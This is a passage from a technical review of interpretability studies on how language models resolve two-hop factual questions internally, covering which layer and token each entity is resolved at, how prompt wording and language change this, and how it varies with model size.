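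Biran and colleagues base their claim about order on the end of the description, where the bridge entity appears at layer 7.7, well before the answer appears at "is". But in the standard account, the model also copies Lennon to "is" and uses it there to find Ono. If Ono is readable at that token before Lennon, the model may not have used Lennon there. Attention could have moved the answer to "is" more or less directly and copied Lennon afterwards without any effect, much like the unused copy of Texas in Gemma.

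The averages do not establish this, because they cover different queries. The figure for the bridge entity comes from 34% of the queries and the figure for the answer from 71%, so the two groups could share as few as 5% of all queries.

Suppose there are 100 queries. In 34, both entities become readable at "is", the bridge entity at layer 18.2 and the answer at layer 21. In another 37, the model takes a shortcut, so the bridge entity never appears and the answer is readable at layer 13.1. The answer's average layer over all 71 queries is 16.9, which is earlier than the bridge entity's 18.2, even though the bridge entity comes first in every query where both appear. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the published averages.

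### Ordering the two within each question

A better test compares the two entities within each question. For question $q$, let $l_q(e)$ be the first layer at which entity $e$ is readable, and compute

$$\Delta_q = l_q(e_3) - l_q(e_2)$$

The result to report is how often $\Delta_q$ is positive, along with how many questions had both entities readable. This way, an easy question cannot lower the answer's average without also counting towards the bridge entity's. The comparison can still mislead if the decoder recognises one kind of name sooner than another.

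Zahedi and colleagues made this comparison at the last token of their Gemma prompts. In 92% of the 25 U.S. questions, the Jacobian lens showed the state before the capital. The median layer of first appearance was 23 for the state and 27 for the capital, out of 34 layers. The logit lens gave the same order but did not show the state until layer 25. A wrong state, taken from another question, was in the top five for at most 16% of questions at any layer.

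In contrast, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of the 30 questions about world cities that Gemma answered correctly. Zahedi and colleagues note that a memorised link between city and capital would produce this pattern. Such links are plausible because texts about a well-known foreign city often mention its country's capital.

But a memorised link can't be the whole explanation. Replacing the country at the city token made Gemma give the new country's capital in 98% of pairs, so the answer depends on the country. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* also supports this. Half of its 100 questions about capitals had a country as the intermediate step, and human reviewers confirmed that only one of the 100 lacked features for its intermediate step.

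The order in which the bridge entity and the answer appear at the last token is therefore a poor test of whether the model used the bridge entity. If the model uses France to find Paris at the token for Lyon, attention can then bring both France and Paris to the last token in the same layer, or bring Paris alone, and neither case would be a shortcut. Similarly, in the U.S. questions, the state appears four layers before the capital at the last token, but that doesn't prove that the model derived the capital from the state there.

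Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, looked for shortcuts at the last token of the source entity instead. They sorted two-hop questions into two sets. The first contained questions that a model could still answer when they masked part of the question or reworded it. The second contained questions that the model could not answer after those changes, but for which it named the right bridge entity when asked to reason step by step. They then measured what share of the 1,000 words ranked highest by the logit lens was related to each entity, according to Wikipedia passages about it.

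In LLaMA 2 7B, 58% of those words were related to the bridge entity in the set without shortcuts, compared with 5% in the shortcut set. The share related to the final answer hardly differed (38% and 35%). They turned this contrast into a score,

$$\mathrm{ARR} = \log\frac{AR(\text{bridge})}{AR(\text{answer})}$$

where $AR$ is the share of related words. A positive score indicates that the model goes through the bridge entity. This rule classified 90% of the shortcut questions and 88% of the others correctly for LLaMA 2 7B. Applied to Gemma's world cities, a score of this kind could show whether the questions in which the capital appears early are also the ones in which the country is weakly represented at the city token.

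### Layer-order inversion

Liu and colleagues more broadly challenge the idea that models resolve hops in order through the layers. They used MQuAKE, a benchmark whose questions chain two to four facts, and kept the questions for which a model correctly answered both the whole chain and each fact on its own. For Llama 3 8B, this left 609 two-hop, 330 three-hop and 275 four-hop questions. They ran Patchscopes on the last token of the source entity's name and on the last token of the question.

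In four-hop questions given to Llama 3 8B, the final entity was first readable at layer 4.24 on average, at the last token, and the first bridge entity at layer 5.61, at the source entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion, since each later entity should become readable at a higher layer if the layers resolve hops in order. The table gives the averages for Llama 3 8B and, for questions in which both entities were readable, how often the final entity came first.

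| Hops | First bridge entity | Final entity | Questions with both | Final entity earlier | Earlier or same layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 258 | 37% | 43% |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 185 | 46% | 59% |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 116 | 70% | 80% |

Liu and colleagues report no inversion in two-hop queries, which is true on average, and suggest that earlier studies missed the effect because they stopped at two hops. But the final entity appears before the bridge entity in 37% of their two-hop questions (95% interval 32–43%). The bridge entity can still appear more than five layers earlier on average because the final entity becomes readable very early in some questions and much later in others.

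The two-hop figure is also far from Gemma's 92% for U.S. cities, but the comparisons differ in several ways. Zahedi and colleagues looked for both entities at one token with a lens that lists single words, while Liu and colleagues mainly compared two tokens and sampled whole descriptions.

Patchscopes can return random text when the inserted state comes from a very early layer. Liu and colleagues note that this text often mentions common entities, such as countries or cities, which may match a bridge entity by accident. They tried to remove these matches by discarding the generated descriptions least similar to the original question. A global filter does this across the whole dataset, and a local filter does it for each question. They also tried ignoring the lowest source layers.

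Mild filtering changed little, so they report results after discarding 90% of the descriptions. In Llama 3 8B's four-hop questions, the inversion shrank but did not disappear. The final entity appeared 1.4 layers before the first bridge entity without a filter, 0.2 layers before it with the global filter (5.76 against 5.93), and 0.8 layers before it with the local filter (5.10 against 5.88).

### Recall and extraction

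To explain the inversion, Liu and colleagues propose that models recall many candidate facts in the early layers, mostly through MLPs, and that attention in the later layers extracts the ones relevant to the answer. In this extension of Geva and colleagues' account of single facts, recall builds up "vertically" through the layers of one token and "horizontally" from token to token as the context grows. For example, by the end of a question about the capital of somebody's country, the wording alone makes some capitals likely before any layer has identified the person.

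They describe the prediction as a mixture of paths. If $x$ is the question, $e_n$ the final entity and $\pi$ one way of getting from one to the other, then

$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\,P(e_n \mid \pi, x)$$

One path goes through every bridge entity, and another recalls the final entity directly. Researchers who follow only the most likely path see what looks like a sequence of hops. When direct recall has a large weight, the answer can appear before the bridge entities. Liu and colleagues compare this early appearance to intuition because it can influence which answer the model selects without changing the steps that lead to the bridge entities.

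Their causal test follows from this equation. Adding noise to the source entity at the start of a run could change the weight of every path at once, so they inserted single noisy states into a normal run instead. They did this for the source entity and the last five tokens of the question, and for attention and MLP outputs separately. Damaging the attention output at the last token in late layers had a clear effect, which grew with the number of hops. The extraction step predicts this, although the standard account also requires attention to bring information to that token.

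The early layers of the last token matter more for the dispute, because the inverted answers appear there. Damaging these layers had a strong effect in GPT-J, but GPT-J's averages never place the final entity ahead of the first bridge entity, with or without filters. For four hops, the averages are 9.47 for the final entity and 5.37 for the first bridge entity. Llama 3 8B's averages do show the inversion, but damaging the same early layers had a much weaker effect there. Neither model shows an early answer that is both ahead of the first bridge entity on average and clearly important for the output.

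### What a defender of sequential hops can reply

Someone who thinks the bridge comes first can accept that the final entity is sometimes readable early but deny that the model uses it at that point. Patchscopes measures only readability, and the noise Liu and colleagues add to a state doesn't show which part of it matters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation of early recall as an intuition-like signal is a hypothesis.

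This reply is supported by the drop in the average layer where the final entity appears, from 10.11 in two-hop questions to 4.24 in four-hop questions. A model that works through the facts one by one cannot finish a longer chain in fewer layers, so the early readings in four-hop questions must come from something other than completed chains. Both sides can agree on that but still disagree about how much those readings contribute to the answer.

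Shortcuts may account for many of them. Liu and colleagues require the model to know each individual fact, but this doesn't screen out shortcuts as Biran and colleagues' filters do. A model that knows all four facts may still guess the final answer from the last relation, especially if the answer is something like a continent or a common language. Liu and colleagues treat shortcuts as part of the phenomenon, since the recall-and-extract account counts them as one of the paths, but including them makes it harder to study how models chain facts.

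The filters are also incomplete, because a description of a country will resemble a question about countries whether or not the inserted state encoded that country. A stricter control would count how often the same early states produce the answer to a different question of the same type, as Zahedi and colleagues did with their wrong states.

However, random hits cannot explain everything. If both first layers were pure noise from the same distribution, the final entity would come first in at most half of the questions. It came first in 70% of the four-hop questions (the lower end of the 95% interval is 61%). Noise could only produce this if it favoured final entities over first bridge entities, which could happen if final entities tend to have more common names. Someone could check this in the dataset.

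Models trained to chain facts do show the expected order. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) examines models that apply the same four layers repeatedly to prompts with a start entity and one relation per hop. Among the first ten intermediate entities in 20-hop chains, those further along the chain become readable by a probe in later loops. The length of chain that the model can solve also rises in steps across loops. With one training method, it increased with every loop and reached 25 hops at the tenth.

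These results show that transformers can resolve hops in sequence, even in long chains, but not that Llama 3 8B does so with facts it learned from ordinary text. The prompts also differ in that each relation comes after the entity it applies to, so attention could not complete the whole chain at the start entity's token, even with enough layers.

For two-hop questions, the bridge entity usually becomes readable before the answer, but in a substantial minority of questions it doesn't. The evidence therefore favours a weaker version of the standard account, in which models often resolve the bridge first but may also recall the answer directly, as Biran and colleagues allow.

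### Where the second hop takes place

The order in which entities become readable doesn't show where the model gets from John Lennon to Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues place this step at the answer position in the later layers. But they looked for the bridge entity, John Lennon, at both "Imagine" and the answer position, and for the final attribute, Yoko Ono, only at the answer position, so their results don't rule out that the attribute was already readable at "Imagine".

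Liu and colleagues looked for the final attribute at the last token of the source entity's name. In Llama 3 8B, it was first readable there at layer 5.20 on average, soon after the bridge entity at 4.61. In GPT-J, it was readable slightly before the bridge entity, at 3.81 compared with 4.35. The final attribute can be readable at this token when the source entity comes after both relations in the question.

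Yang, Sun and colleagues also found signs of the final answer at the source entity in LLaMA 2. The answer's average rank in the vocabulary settles at about 980 there before attention moves information to the end of the prompt. That is far from the top rank, but close to the rank from which attention extracted attributes in Geva and colleagues' single-fact study. The answer seems to be one of many associations present at the source entity. It was about as strongly represented in shortcut questions as in the others, so its presence does not show that the model completed the second hop there.

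In the strongest version of this alternative, the model finishes computing the answer at the end of the description, and attention only copies it. Several experiments count against that. In Gemma, swapping Texas for California at "Dallas" still works at layer 21, so the model would have only layers 22 to 24 to finish computing the capital there before attention copies it.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* provides a stronger objection by inserting states from neutral sentences such as "This is about Japan", which hold no answer prepared for the question. When such a state was inserted at the end of the description, unedited models gave the right answer for the inserted entity in 57–68% of cases, so later processing had to select or compute that answer. On the same questions with their original facts, the models were right in only 43–51% of cases.

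The remaining layers at the description end could have done this after the insertion, but the study's training experiment limits that possibility. Qwen2.5-7B answered most of the two-hop questions correctly when the state at the description end still resembled a neutral mention of the new entity at layer 24, where reading ends. The squared distance between the two states was 16% of the neutral state's squared length, so some trace of a prepared answer could remain, but most of what later tokens could read there resembled the entity. In models trained this way at an earlier layer of the reading window, restoring the old entity's state lowered accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%.

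Yang, Sun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by lowering the scores of bridge-related words in the states at the source entity. They changed the word scores, mapped them back into a state with an approximate inverse of the output matrix, and let the model continue. The answer's probability fell, more in LLaMA 2 7B than in 13B. Their rule excluded words also related to the source entity, but it still lowered words that the bridge entity shares only with the answer, which for France and Paris might include "French". Some of the drop could come from damage to information about the answer itself.

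If the description end supplies an entity rather than a finished answer, the second hop may take place at the answer position, as the standard account says. MLP updates play a larger role there, which fits this account because MLPs seem to do most of the recall in single-fact studies. But in LLaMA 2 13B, the updates that Biran and colleagues counted come some 15 layers after the answer is first readable, so they may only convert an answer the model already has into the word it is about to produce.

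The clearest evidence that models resolve hops at the answer position comes from models trained specifically on chained questions. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) uses probes on questions like "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of" someone. Each hop has 100 possible entities, so guessing gives 1% accuracy. Only the final token, a space after "Answer:", consistently encoded the entities of all four hops. Probes at other tokens had low accuracy. The person's name comes after all four relations, so the model could have resolved hops there, but there is little sign that it did.

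*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also finds, in a small trained model, that the second hop starts at a later token than the first. It starts at the second relation's token, where the relation's probability falls as the answer's rises. But the prompt puts that relation last, so no earlier token could have completed the chain.

Pretrained models may do something in between. An attention head applies a linear map to what it reads from a token, so it can read a state that represents France and write something closer to Paris. The second hop would then happen during the transfer, like extraction in single-fact recall, and the relation "capital" would determine which heads respond. This fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that a model can finish preparing an entity's representation at the entity's own tokens in early layers, because later tokens would only need to select from what is there.

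Extraction would explain both the failed swap at Gemma's last token and why the country and its capital often appear there in the same layer. It less easily explains the U.S. questions, in which the state appears four layers before the capital. The model might extract the two at different layers, or the lens might detect state names at earlier layers than their capitals.

Shalev Merin's arithmetic experiments suggest how to distinguish transferring an intermediate result from transferring the answer. Exchanging two problems' states at all positions between the intermediate equation and the answer position revealed almost no transfer of the intermediate result. But when the problems had different answers, the exchange produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs. The states before the answer position may therefore hold a weak trace of the answer, or of the numbers needed to compute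 it, mostly at the equals sign just before that position.

For factual questions, one could exchange states between prompts that ask for different attributes. For example, the state at the end of "the main language of the country containing Machu Picchu" could be inserted at the end of "the capital of the country containing the Eiffel Tower". The model should answer Lima if later tokens get the country from the inserted state, and Spanish if they get a finished answer from it. Repeating this at every layer up to the handoff would show whether the state at the end of the description ever switches from supplying the bridge entity to supplying the final attribute.

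## How the locations change with the wording of the prompt

Most of the measurements so far come from prompts that name the source entity last, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The prompt "Imagine's performer's spouse is" uses the same facts and has the same answer, but it names the source entity first, then the first hop's relation, then the second hop's. Since a token's state can depend only on that token and the ones before it, the reordering changes where a model can resolve each hop.

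### The two wordings token by token

The table shows which entities the prompt has identified by each token.

| Position | "Of" wording | Identified so far | Possessive wording | Identified so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | neither | Imagine | neither |
| 2 | spouse | neither | 's | neither |
| 3 | of | neither | performer | John Lennon |
| 4 | the | neither | 's | John Lennon |
| 5 | performer | neither | spouse | John Lennon, Yoko Ono |
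| 6 | of | neither | is | John Lennon, Yoko Ono |
| 7 | Imagine | John Lennon, Yoko Ono | | |
| 8 | is | John Lennon, Yoko Ono | | |

In the "of" wording, both entities become identifiable at the same token, so a model could complete the whole chain at "Imagine" and only copy the result to "is". In the possessive wording, the description ends at "performer", two tokens before the second relation. "Imagine's performer's birthplace is" starts with the same four tokens, so the model's states at those tokens are identical for both prompts and cannot depend on whether the question asks for Yoko Ono or Liverpool. They may already encode her name among many associations with Lennon, but the model has to select it at "spouse" or "is".

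This makes the possessive wording useful for resolving an ambiguity in the Qwen2.5-7B experiment. When Shalev Merin replaced the country at the city's token, the edit might also have replaced a capital the model had already worked out, because the word "capital" came earlier in the prompt. In "Lyon's country's capital is", the model processes "country" before it reads "capital". If replacing France at "country" changed the answer, the model would have to be selecting the capital afterwards.

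The attention rule determines the earliest token at which each hop can happen, but not the layer. The single-fact studies suggest that the layers also differ between wordings, because they found that models enrich a name at its own token over the early layers. In the "of" wording, "performer" comes before "Imagine", so the enrichment at "Imagine" can favour Lennon from the start. In the possessive wording, "performer" comes after "Imagine", so the enrichment can't depend on the relation, and attention at "performer" then has to collect the relevant part. If models work this way, the bridge entity should form in higher layers in the possessive wording, leaving fewer layers for the second hop.

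### Logit flow in possessive prompts

In *Back Attention*, the main study of the possessive wording, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) argue that the "of" wording makes some earlier findings unsurprising. With "of", the source entity and the last token both come after the two relations, so the whole question is available at both positions.

Their method, logit flow, works with single neurons. An MLP's update to a state is a sum of vectors, one per neuron, and they break up each attention head's update in a similar way. To score a neuron that adds the vector $v$ in layer $l$, they measure how much it raises the log probability of the model's eventual prediction $s$:

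$$\mathrm{Imp}(v) = \log p\left(s \mid h_i^{(l-1)} + v\right) - \log p\left(s \mid h_i^{(l-1)}\right)$$

The probabilities come from multiplying each vector by the output matrix, as in the logit lens.

A neuron in a low layer can matter without pointing towards the answer itself, by activating neurons in later layers that do. To find these, Yu and colleagues take the 300 attention neurons with the highest scores. Each attention neuron $a$ has an input direction $k_a$, and it becomes more active the further its input points that way. They score an earlier MLP neuron with output $u$ by

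$$A(u) = \sum_{a=1}^{300} \mathrm{Imp}(a)\,(k_a \cdot u)$$

They add up both scores for each token and layer, which gives a map of where the prediction comes from.

They first applied this to 889 single-fact prompts, such as "Mozart's mother is" (Maria), in LLaMA 2 7B and found four stages. They give one range of layers for the first two stages and another for the last two, with layers numbered from 0 to 31.

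| Stage | Token | Main components | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity subject enrichment | Mozart | MLP | 7–20 |
| Entity attribute extraction | Mozart | Attention | 7–20 |
| Relation subject enrichment | mother, is | MLP | 20–31 |
| Relation attribute extraction | mother, is | Attention and MLP | 20–31 |

In the first two stages, the state at "Mozart" gathers facts about him, including the names of both his parents. In the last two, the states at "mother" and "is" combine those facts with the relation. Yu and colleagues checked this by comparing the scores of the right answer and a conflicting one, such as Maria and Leopold, at each token. The state at the name did not separate the two answers. At the relation and the last token, the gap between the scores began to grow after the extraction stage at the name. The first result follows from the attention rule, since the state at "Mozart"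 is the same whether the next word is "mother" or "father". The second is more informative, because the model could have combined the facts with the relation only at the last token.

These single-fact results carry over to two-hop prompts more directly in the possessive wording than in the "of" wording. "Mozart's mother's spouse is" begins exactly like "Mozart's mother is", so the states up to "mother" are the same in both, including anything the model has computed about Maria by that point. By contrast, "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" differ from the second token on, so the first hop could work differently in each.

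Importance scores from single-fact prompts do not carry over to two-hop prompts, because they measure a contribution to a different answer. For the 889 two-hop prompts that LLaMA 2 7B answered correctly, attention neurons at the relation tokens had much lower scores than in the single-fact prompts. The model may still use "mother", because the score measures how much a neuron promotes "Leopold", and a neuron that helps to identify Maria at that token may do little to promote "Leopold" until later layers use that information. Logit flow is therefore better at finding where the model promotes an answer than where it resolves the bridge entity.

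Yu and colleagues place the step from Mozart's features to his mother in layers 20–31, starting at a relative depth of 0.63. Patchscopes found bridge entities in the "of" wording at about 0.19, but in a larger model, LLaMA 2 13B. This difference doesn't establish that the possessive wording delays the first hop, as predicted above, because the models and methods also differ. In Gemma, switching from the Jacobian lens to the logit lens alone moved the first hop 15 layers later. Logit flow scores its neurons with the logit lens's readout, so we would expect it to give a late result with either wording.

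### A first relation that produces the bridge entity

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses prompts that list an entity, the first relation, and then the second relation, which is the possessive order without the grammar. Its model is a small 8-layer GPT-2-style transformer trained from scratch on random facts. The logit lens shows the bridge entity at the first relation's token by layer 5, and the second hop starting at the second relation's token in the layers above.

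Two further experiments support this. In the first, the researchers replaced the layer-5 state at the first relation with a state from another fact that leads to the same bridge entity. To keep the model from using an answer prepared in advance, they also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question that has a different answer. Early in training, the model usually stopped giving the right answer after these replacements. Later it still answered correctly, and this change coincided with its improvement on unseen two-hop questions. The state at the first relation now represented the entity in a form that didn't depend on which fact had led to it. In the second experiment, adding noise to the state at the first relation lowered accuracy, so the model uses that state.

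The second experiment fitted a linear map from a token's state after layer 5 to its state after the last layer. For single facts, the map was almost exact at the relation's token, so the upper layers did little more than turn an entity that was already resolved into an output. For two-hop prompts, the map was much less accurate at the second relation's token, and it improved gradually when fitted from higher layers. The model therefore does some of the second hop at that token after layer 5.

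Both results match the token-by-token prediction for this word order, partly because of how the model learned its facts. Training included every one-hop fact as a sequence of entity, relation and value, so the model learned to produce the bridge entity right after the first relation. A two-hop prompt starts with the same two tokens, and its states at those tokens are the same as in the one-hop fact. Ordinary text gives a model much less training in this, because "Imagine's performer" is more likely to be followed by a verb than by "John Lennon".

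### Four hops at the last token

A model trained on the opposite word order resolves its hops at the end of the prompt instead. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* trains a 12-layer GPT-2 on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", followed by "Answer:" and a space. As the previous section described, all four entities in its four-hop questions were consistently readable only at that final space, even though the name also follows all the relations.

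To test which entities the model uses, the researchers paired each question with another whose entities differed at only one hop. They copied the last token's state from one question into the other and measured the drop in the right answer's probability. When the first entity differed, copying the state had the strongest effect in layer 1 and little effect above it. For the second entity, the effect came mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the third and fourth entities followed in higher layers. The effect disappears once the model has moved on to the next hop, because the two questions have the same entities from there on.

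Copying in states from an unrelated question had no significant effect at the tokens between the name and the final space. It did have an effect at the relation tokens, which lasted until about layer 4 for the relation of the fourth hop. The researchers attribute this to the last token not reading that relation until then. When they copied only the MLP outputs, the relation tokens mattered only in the first layer, so the model does little processing at those tokens afterwards. The last token seems to read the name first and then each relation when that relation is needed.

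This is a clear example of the model gathering the parts of the question at the answer position and doing every hop there, which the attention rule allows with either wording.

Pretrained models don't show the same sequence at the last token. Liu and colleagues applied Patchscopes to the last token of four-hop questions and found these average first layers.

| Entity readable at the last token | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J |
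|---|---|---|
| First bridge entity | 19.4 | 13.0 |
| Second bridge entity | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Third bridge entity | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| Final entity | 4.2 | 9.5 |

In both pretrained models, the entities become readable in the reverse of their order in the chain. In the trained model, the order of the layers follows the chain, and the copying experiment shows that the model uses the entities in that order. The averages for the pretrained models show only when each entity becomes readable, and the early readings may include guesses from the wording (see the previous section). Still, word order probably doesn't explain why natural and artificial questions give opposite results, since both can put the relations before the name.

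### Why training changes the location

The attention rule limits where a model can resolve each hop, and training determines which of those locations it uses. Several features of the four-hop dataset could favour resolving hops at the last token.

The training text differs from ordinary text in how it states single facts. It puts the name before the relation, as in "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", while the questions put the name after the relation. Outside the questions, the model never has to produce Jennifer's instructor from a relation that came before her name, so it learns to combine the name and the relation at a token after the name. Ordinary text states facts in both orders, so a pretrained model gets practice with each.

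The dataset also gives every person a fixed place in the chain. Its 500 people form five levels of 100, each fact leads from one level to the next, and all questions start from the lowest level. The model can therefore store each person's facts for use at a single depth. Lennon may be the source entity in one ordinary question and the bridge entity in another, so a model that resolved both hops at one token would need facts about him in both low and high layers.

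The models also differ in how much practice they had with chained questions. The four-hop training set contained 2 million questions, all with the same ending. Pretrained models have seen far more text, but little of it consists of chained questions without intermediate steps. Gathering facts at a name as soon as it appears helps them with almost any text that mentions the name, whatever comes next.

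These explanations are plausible readings of the two training sets, but neither study tested them by varying the features. The 8-layer and 12-layer models also differ in depth, facts and number of hops, so comparing where they resolve each step doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

### The same facts in different words

Gong and colleagues did hold the facts and the model fixed. For their Concept Lens test, they took 1,518 prompts with the form "Fact: The [relation] of the [description] is" and mechanically rewrote each one in three ways. A question about Peru could look like this:

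- Question form: "What is the capital of the country containing Machu Picchu?"
- Description first: "Given the country containing Machu Picchu, provide its capital."
- Explicit retrieval: "From the description below, identify the capital", followed by the description on its own line.

All three prompt forms end with "Please provide only the answer:". The description refers to the bridge entity only indirectly. Only the second form puts the description before the final relation, so in that form the second hop cannot finish at the end of the description.

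The table gives the share of prompts in which the bridge entity reached the top ten somewhere in a wide band of layers, measured with the Jacobian lens for the entity's first token and with Concept Lens for its whole name.

| Model | Wording | First token | Whole name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Question | 42% | 31% |
| | Description first | 52% | 33% |
| | Explicit retrieval | 60% | 43% |
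| Gemma-3-12B | Question | 72% | 56% |
| | Description first | 67% | 53% |
| | Explicit retrieval | 63% | 43% |
| Qwen3-14B | Question | 3% | 0.3% |
| | Description first | 19% | 4% |
| | Explicit retrieval | 11% | 2% |

Wording matters, but the order of description and relation doesn't explain the pattern. The question and explicit-retrieval forms both put the relation first, yet their results are the furthest apart in Llama and Gemma, and the order of the two forms is reversed between those models. The description-first form does best only in Qwen.

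On the full set of 2,400 prompts in their original form, the same procedure recovered 32% of the names in Qwen. The 1,518 prompts are only a subset of these, but a drop to 4% or less suggests that the instruction to give only the answer changes what the lens can read. Gong and colleagues suggest that Qwen may not consistently form the bridge entity under these prompts. Alternatively, Qwen may form the entity in a way that the lens doesn't detect, and the test can't distinguish these possibilities. The test also can't show whether the entity moved to another layer, because a success anywhere in the band counts.

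*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* compares unedited Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 213 chains of facts, each worded both as a sentence to complete and as a question. The model answered 51% correctly as sentences and 40% as questions, so at least 11% of the chains worked only as a sentence. Analysing all the correct answers in each form would therefore mean comparing somewhat different facts, and a difference in the average layer at which a step is resolved could come from the facts rather than the wording. The comparison should include only chains that the model answers correctly in both forms.

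### Word order across languages

*Bridge Routing Heads* uses the same two-hop questions in five languages, keeping the source entity's name in English. Korean puts the source entity first, so the question about the capital of Rod Laver's country translates word for word as roughly "Rod Laver's nationality's capital is what?" Japanese and Chinese also normally put the possessor first, while Spanish puts it last, like the English wording with "of".

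This offers a rough check on Yu and colleagues' claim, made without comparative figures, that models are less accurate on the possessive wording. For each language, the study counts the questions for which a model knows both facts and fails on the shortcut prompts. Its counts let us calculate the share of these questions that the models answered correctly.

| Language | Source entity | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
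|---|---|---|---|
| English | Last | 35% | 41% |
| Spanish | Last | 33% | 25% |
| Korean | First | 35% | 27% |
| Japanese | First | 33% | 33% |
| Chinese | First | 30% | 30% |

Putting the source entity first doesn't consistently lower accuracy. Llama does as well in Korean as in English, and Qwen does worst in Spanish. The models may still do worse on English possessive chains, perhaps because people rarely write them, whereas the Korean order is normal in that language. But the attention rule by itself doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much in models of this size.

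The study's evidence about location comes only from the final colon of the prompt, where the researchers copied MLP and attention outputs from one language into another. Copying the MLP outputs had little effect in the early layers, but the effect rose steeply after about layer 60 of 80, and this pattern was nearly the same for every pair of languages. The effect of copying the attention outputs differed much more from pair to pair. That would make sense if word order changed which tokens the last token attends to but not what the MLPs do with the result.

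The attention heads in Llama fit this idea only loosely. Besides a set of heads used for all five languages, the study identified separate sets for Korean, Japanese, Chinese and Spanish. The Spanish set shared no heads with the others. Korean, Japanese and Chinese all put the source entity first, but only the Japanese set overlapped with the other two, and each overlap was around 5% of the heads in either set. In Qwen, all six pairs overlapped, including those with Spanish. Vocabulary and script change along with word order, so none of these results isolates the effect of order.

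### Canberra at the question mark

A question can also spread the two hops over two sentences. Zahedi and colleagues told Gemma-3-4B-it that the Sydney Opera House is in a country, then asked for that country's capital and ended the prompt with an instruction to reason in steps. The first sentence gives the source entity and the first relation, and the second relation, "capital", appears only in the second sentence. The building is not in the capital, so a lens that returned "Canberra" could not just be decoding the building's city.

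At the question mark, the Jacobian lens ranks "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34, and the logit lens does so from layer 27. The model has not yet written "Australia" or any other part of its reasoning, and the instruction to think step by step still separates the question mark from the answer position. So a final attribute can become readable at the end of the question, before the end of the prompt. Examining only the prompt's last token would miss this.

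In the Dallas prompt, which ends in "is", the same lens in the same model ranked "Austin" first at the last token only from layer 31. The two cases differ by six layers, but we can't attribute this gap to the wording, because the facts also differ and the Sydney question uses a chat format. The Sydney example isn't typical even of multi-hop questions in that format. Among 44 such questions that Gemma answered correctly, the right answer ranked first at some token before the reasoning in 43% with the Jacobian lens and 39% with the logit lens. A wrong answer of the same kind did so in at most 5%.

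Zahedi and colleagues did not edit the states in these questions, so it is unknown whether the model uses "Canberra" at the question mark. It might work out the capital again after writing "Australia". Replacing the state at the question mark with one from a question about a landmark in another country would test whether the final answer depends on that state.

### Separating wording from training

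The comparisons in this section differ in what they hold constant.

| Comparison | Same model | Same facts | What changes besides wording | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rewritten forms, Concept Lens | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Readability within a band of layers |
| Sentence or question, Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Accuracy |
| Five languages | Yes | Partly | Language and script | Accuracy, and effects at the final colon |
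| "Of" (LLaMA 2 13B) or possessive (LLaMA 2 7B) | No | Same collection, different selection | Model size, method | Token and layer |
| Dallas or Sydney, Gemma | Yes | No | Chat format | Token and layer |
| 8-layer or 12-layer trained model | No | No | Training, depth, number of hops, method | Token and layer |

The first two comparisons change only the wording, but they don't measure location. The others measure location at least in part, but they also change something besides the wording. In particular, the difference between finding the bridge entity at the first relation and finding it at the last token could come from either the wording or the training.

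The smallest useful experiment would need only one pretrained model, such as Gemma. One could write each question as "The capital of the state of Dallas is" and "Dallas's state's capital is", and keep the cities for which the model answers both correctly. One would then copy in the full hidden state from the same question about Oakland, one token and one layer at a time, and record when the answer changes to Sacramento. With 34 layers and about six token positions where the hidden states can differ between the cities, this takes roughly 200 runs per pair of cities for the possessive wording and fewer for the other.

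If the model resolves the first hop at the end of the description, the token whose activation determines the answer in the possessive wording should change from "Dallas" to "state" in the lower layers, and then to "capital" or "is". If the last token instead gathers the parts of the question itself, as in the four-hop model, copying the activation at "Dallas" from another question should keep changing the answer until a late layer, and copying the activation at "state" should have little effect at any layer. To check that an effect at "state" comes from the bridge entity, one could copy from a question about Houston, which should leave the answer as Austin because Houston is also in Texas.

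To separate out the effect of training, an experiment would also have to vary whether the model starts pretrained or from random weights. The four-hop study already supplies most of the materials. Its researchers trained both kinds of model on the same invented facts, and the pretrained GPT-2 learned the task, but they located the entities only in the model that started from random weights. One could train both kinds on two-hop questions in both wordings, all ending in "is", with the single facts also stated in both orders. The two models should have the same architecture, unlike the original pair, which encoded token positions differently.

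The experiment would produce four maps of token and layer, one for each combination of model and wording. If changing the wording moved the bridge entity from the name to the first relation in both models, word order would be responsible. If the bridge entity stayed at the last token in the model trained from scratch but followed the end of the description in the pretrained one, the difference would come from pretraining. If it followed the end of the description in all four cases, the last-token result would probably depend on something the experiment had removed, such as the fixed "Answer:" ending or the single order in which the original text stated its facts.

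## How the locations change with model size and depth

Patchscopes first recovers the bridge entity at the end of its description at layer 27.1 on average in LLaMA 3 70B and at layer 8.9 in LLaMA 3 8B. The relative depths are much closer, at 0.34 of the larger model's 80 layers and 0.28 of the smaller model's 32.

Designers can add parameters by widening the states, adding layers, or both, so a model with more parameters is not always deeper. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, while the smaller Gemma-3-4B-it has 34.

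### Six models on one scale

Biran and colleagues applied the same method to six models, so their averages are the best place to start. The table shows these averages for correctly answered queries, with relative depth in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at description end | Final attribute at answer position | Layers between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (0.28) | 16.2 (0.51) | 7.3 |
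| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (0.19) | 16.9 (0.42) | 9.2 |
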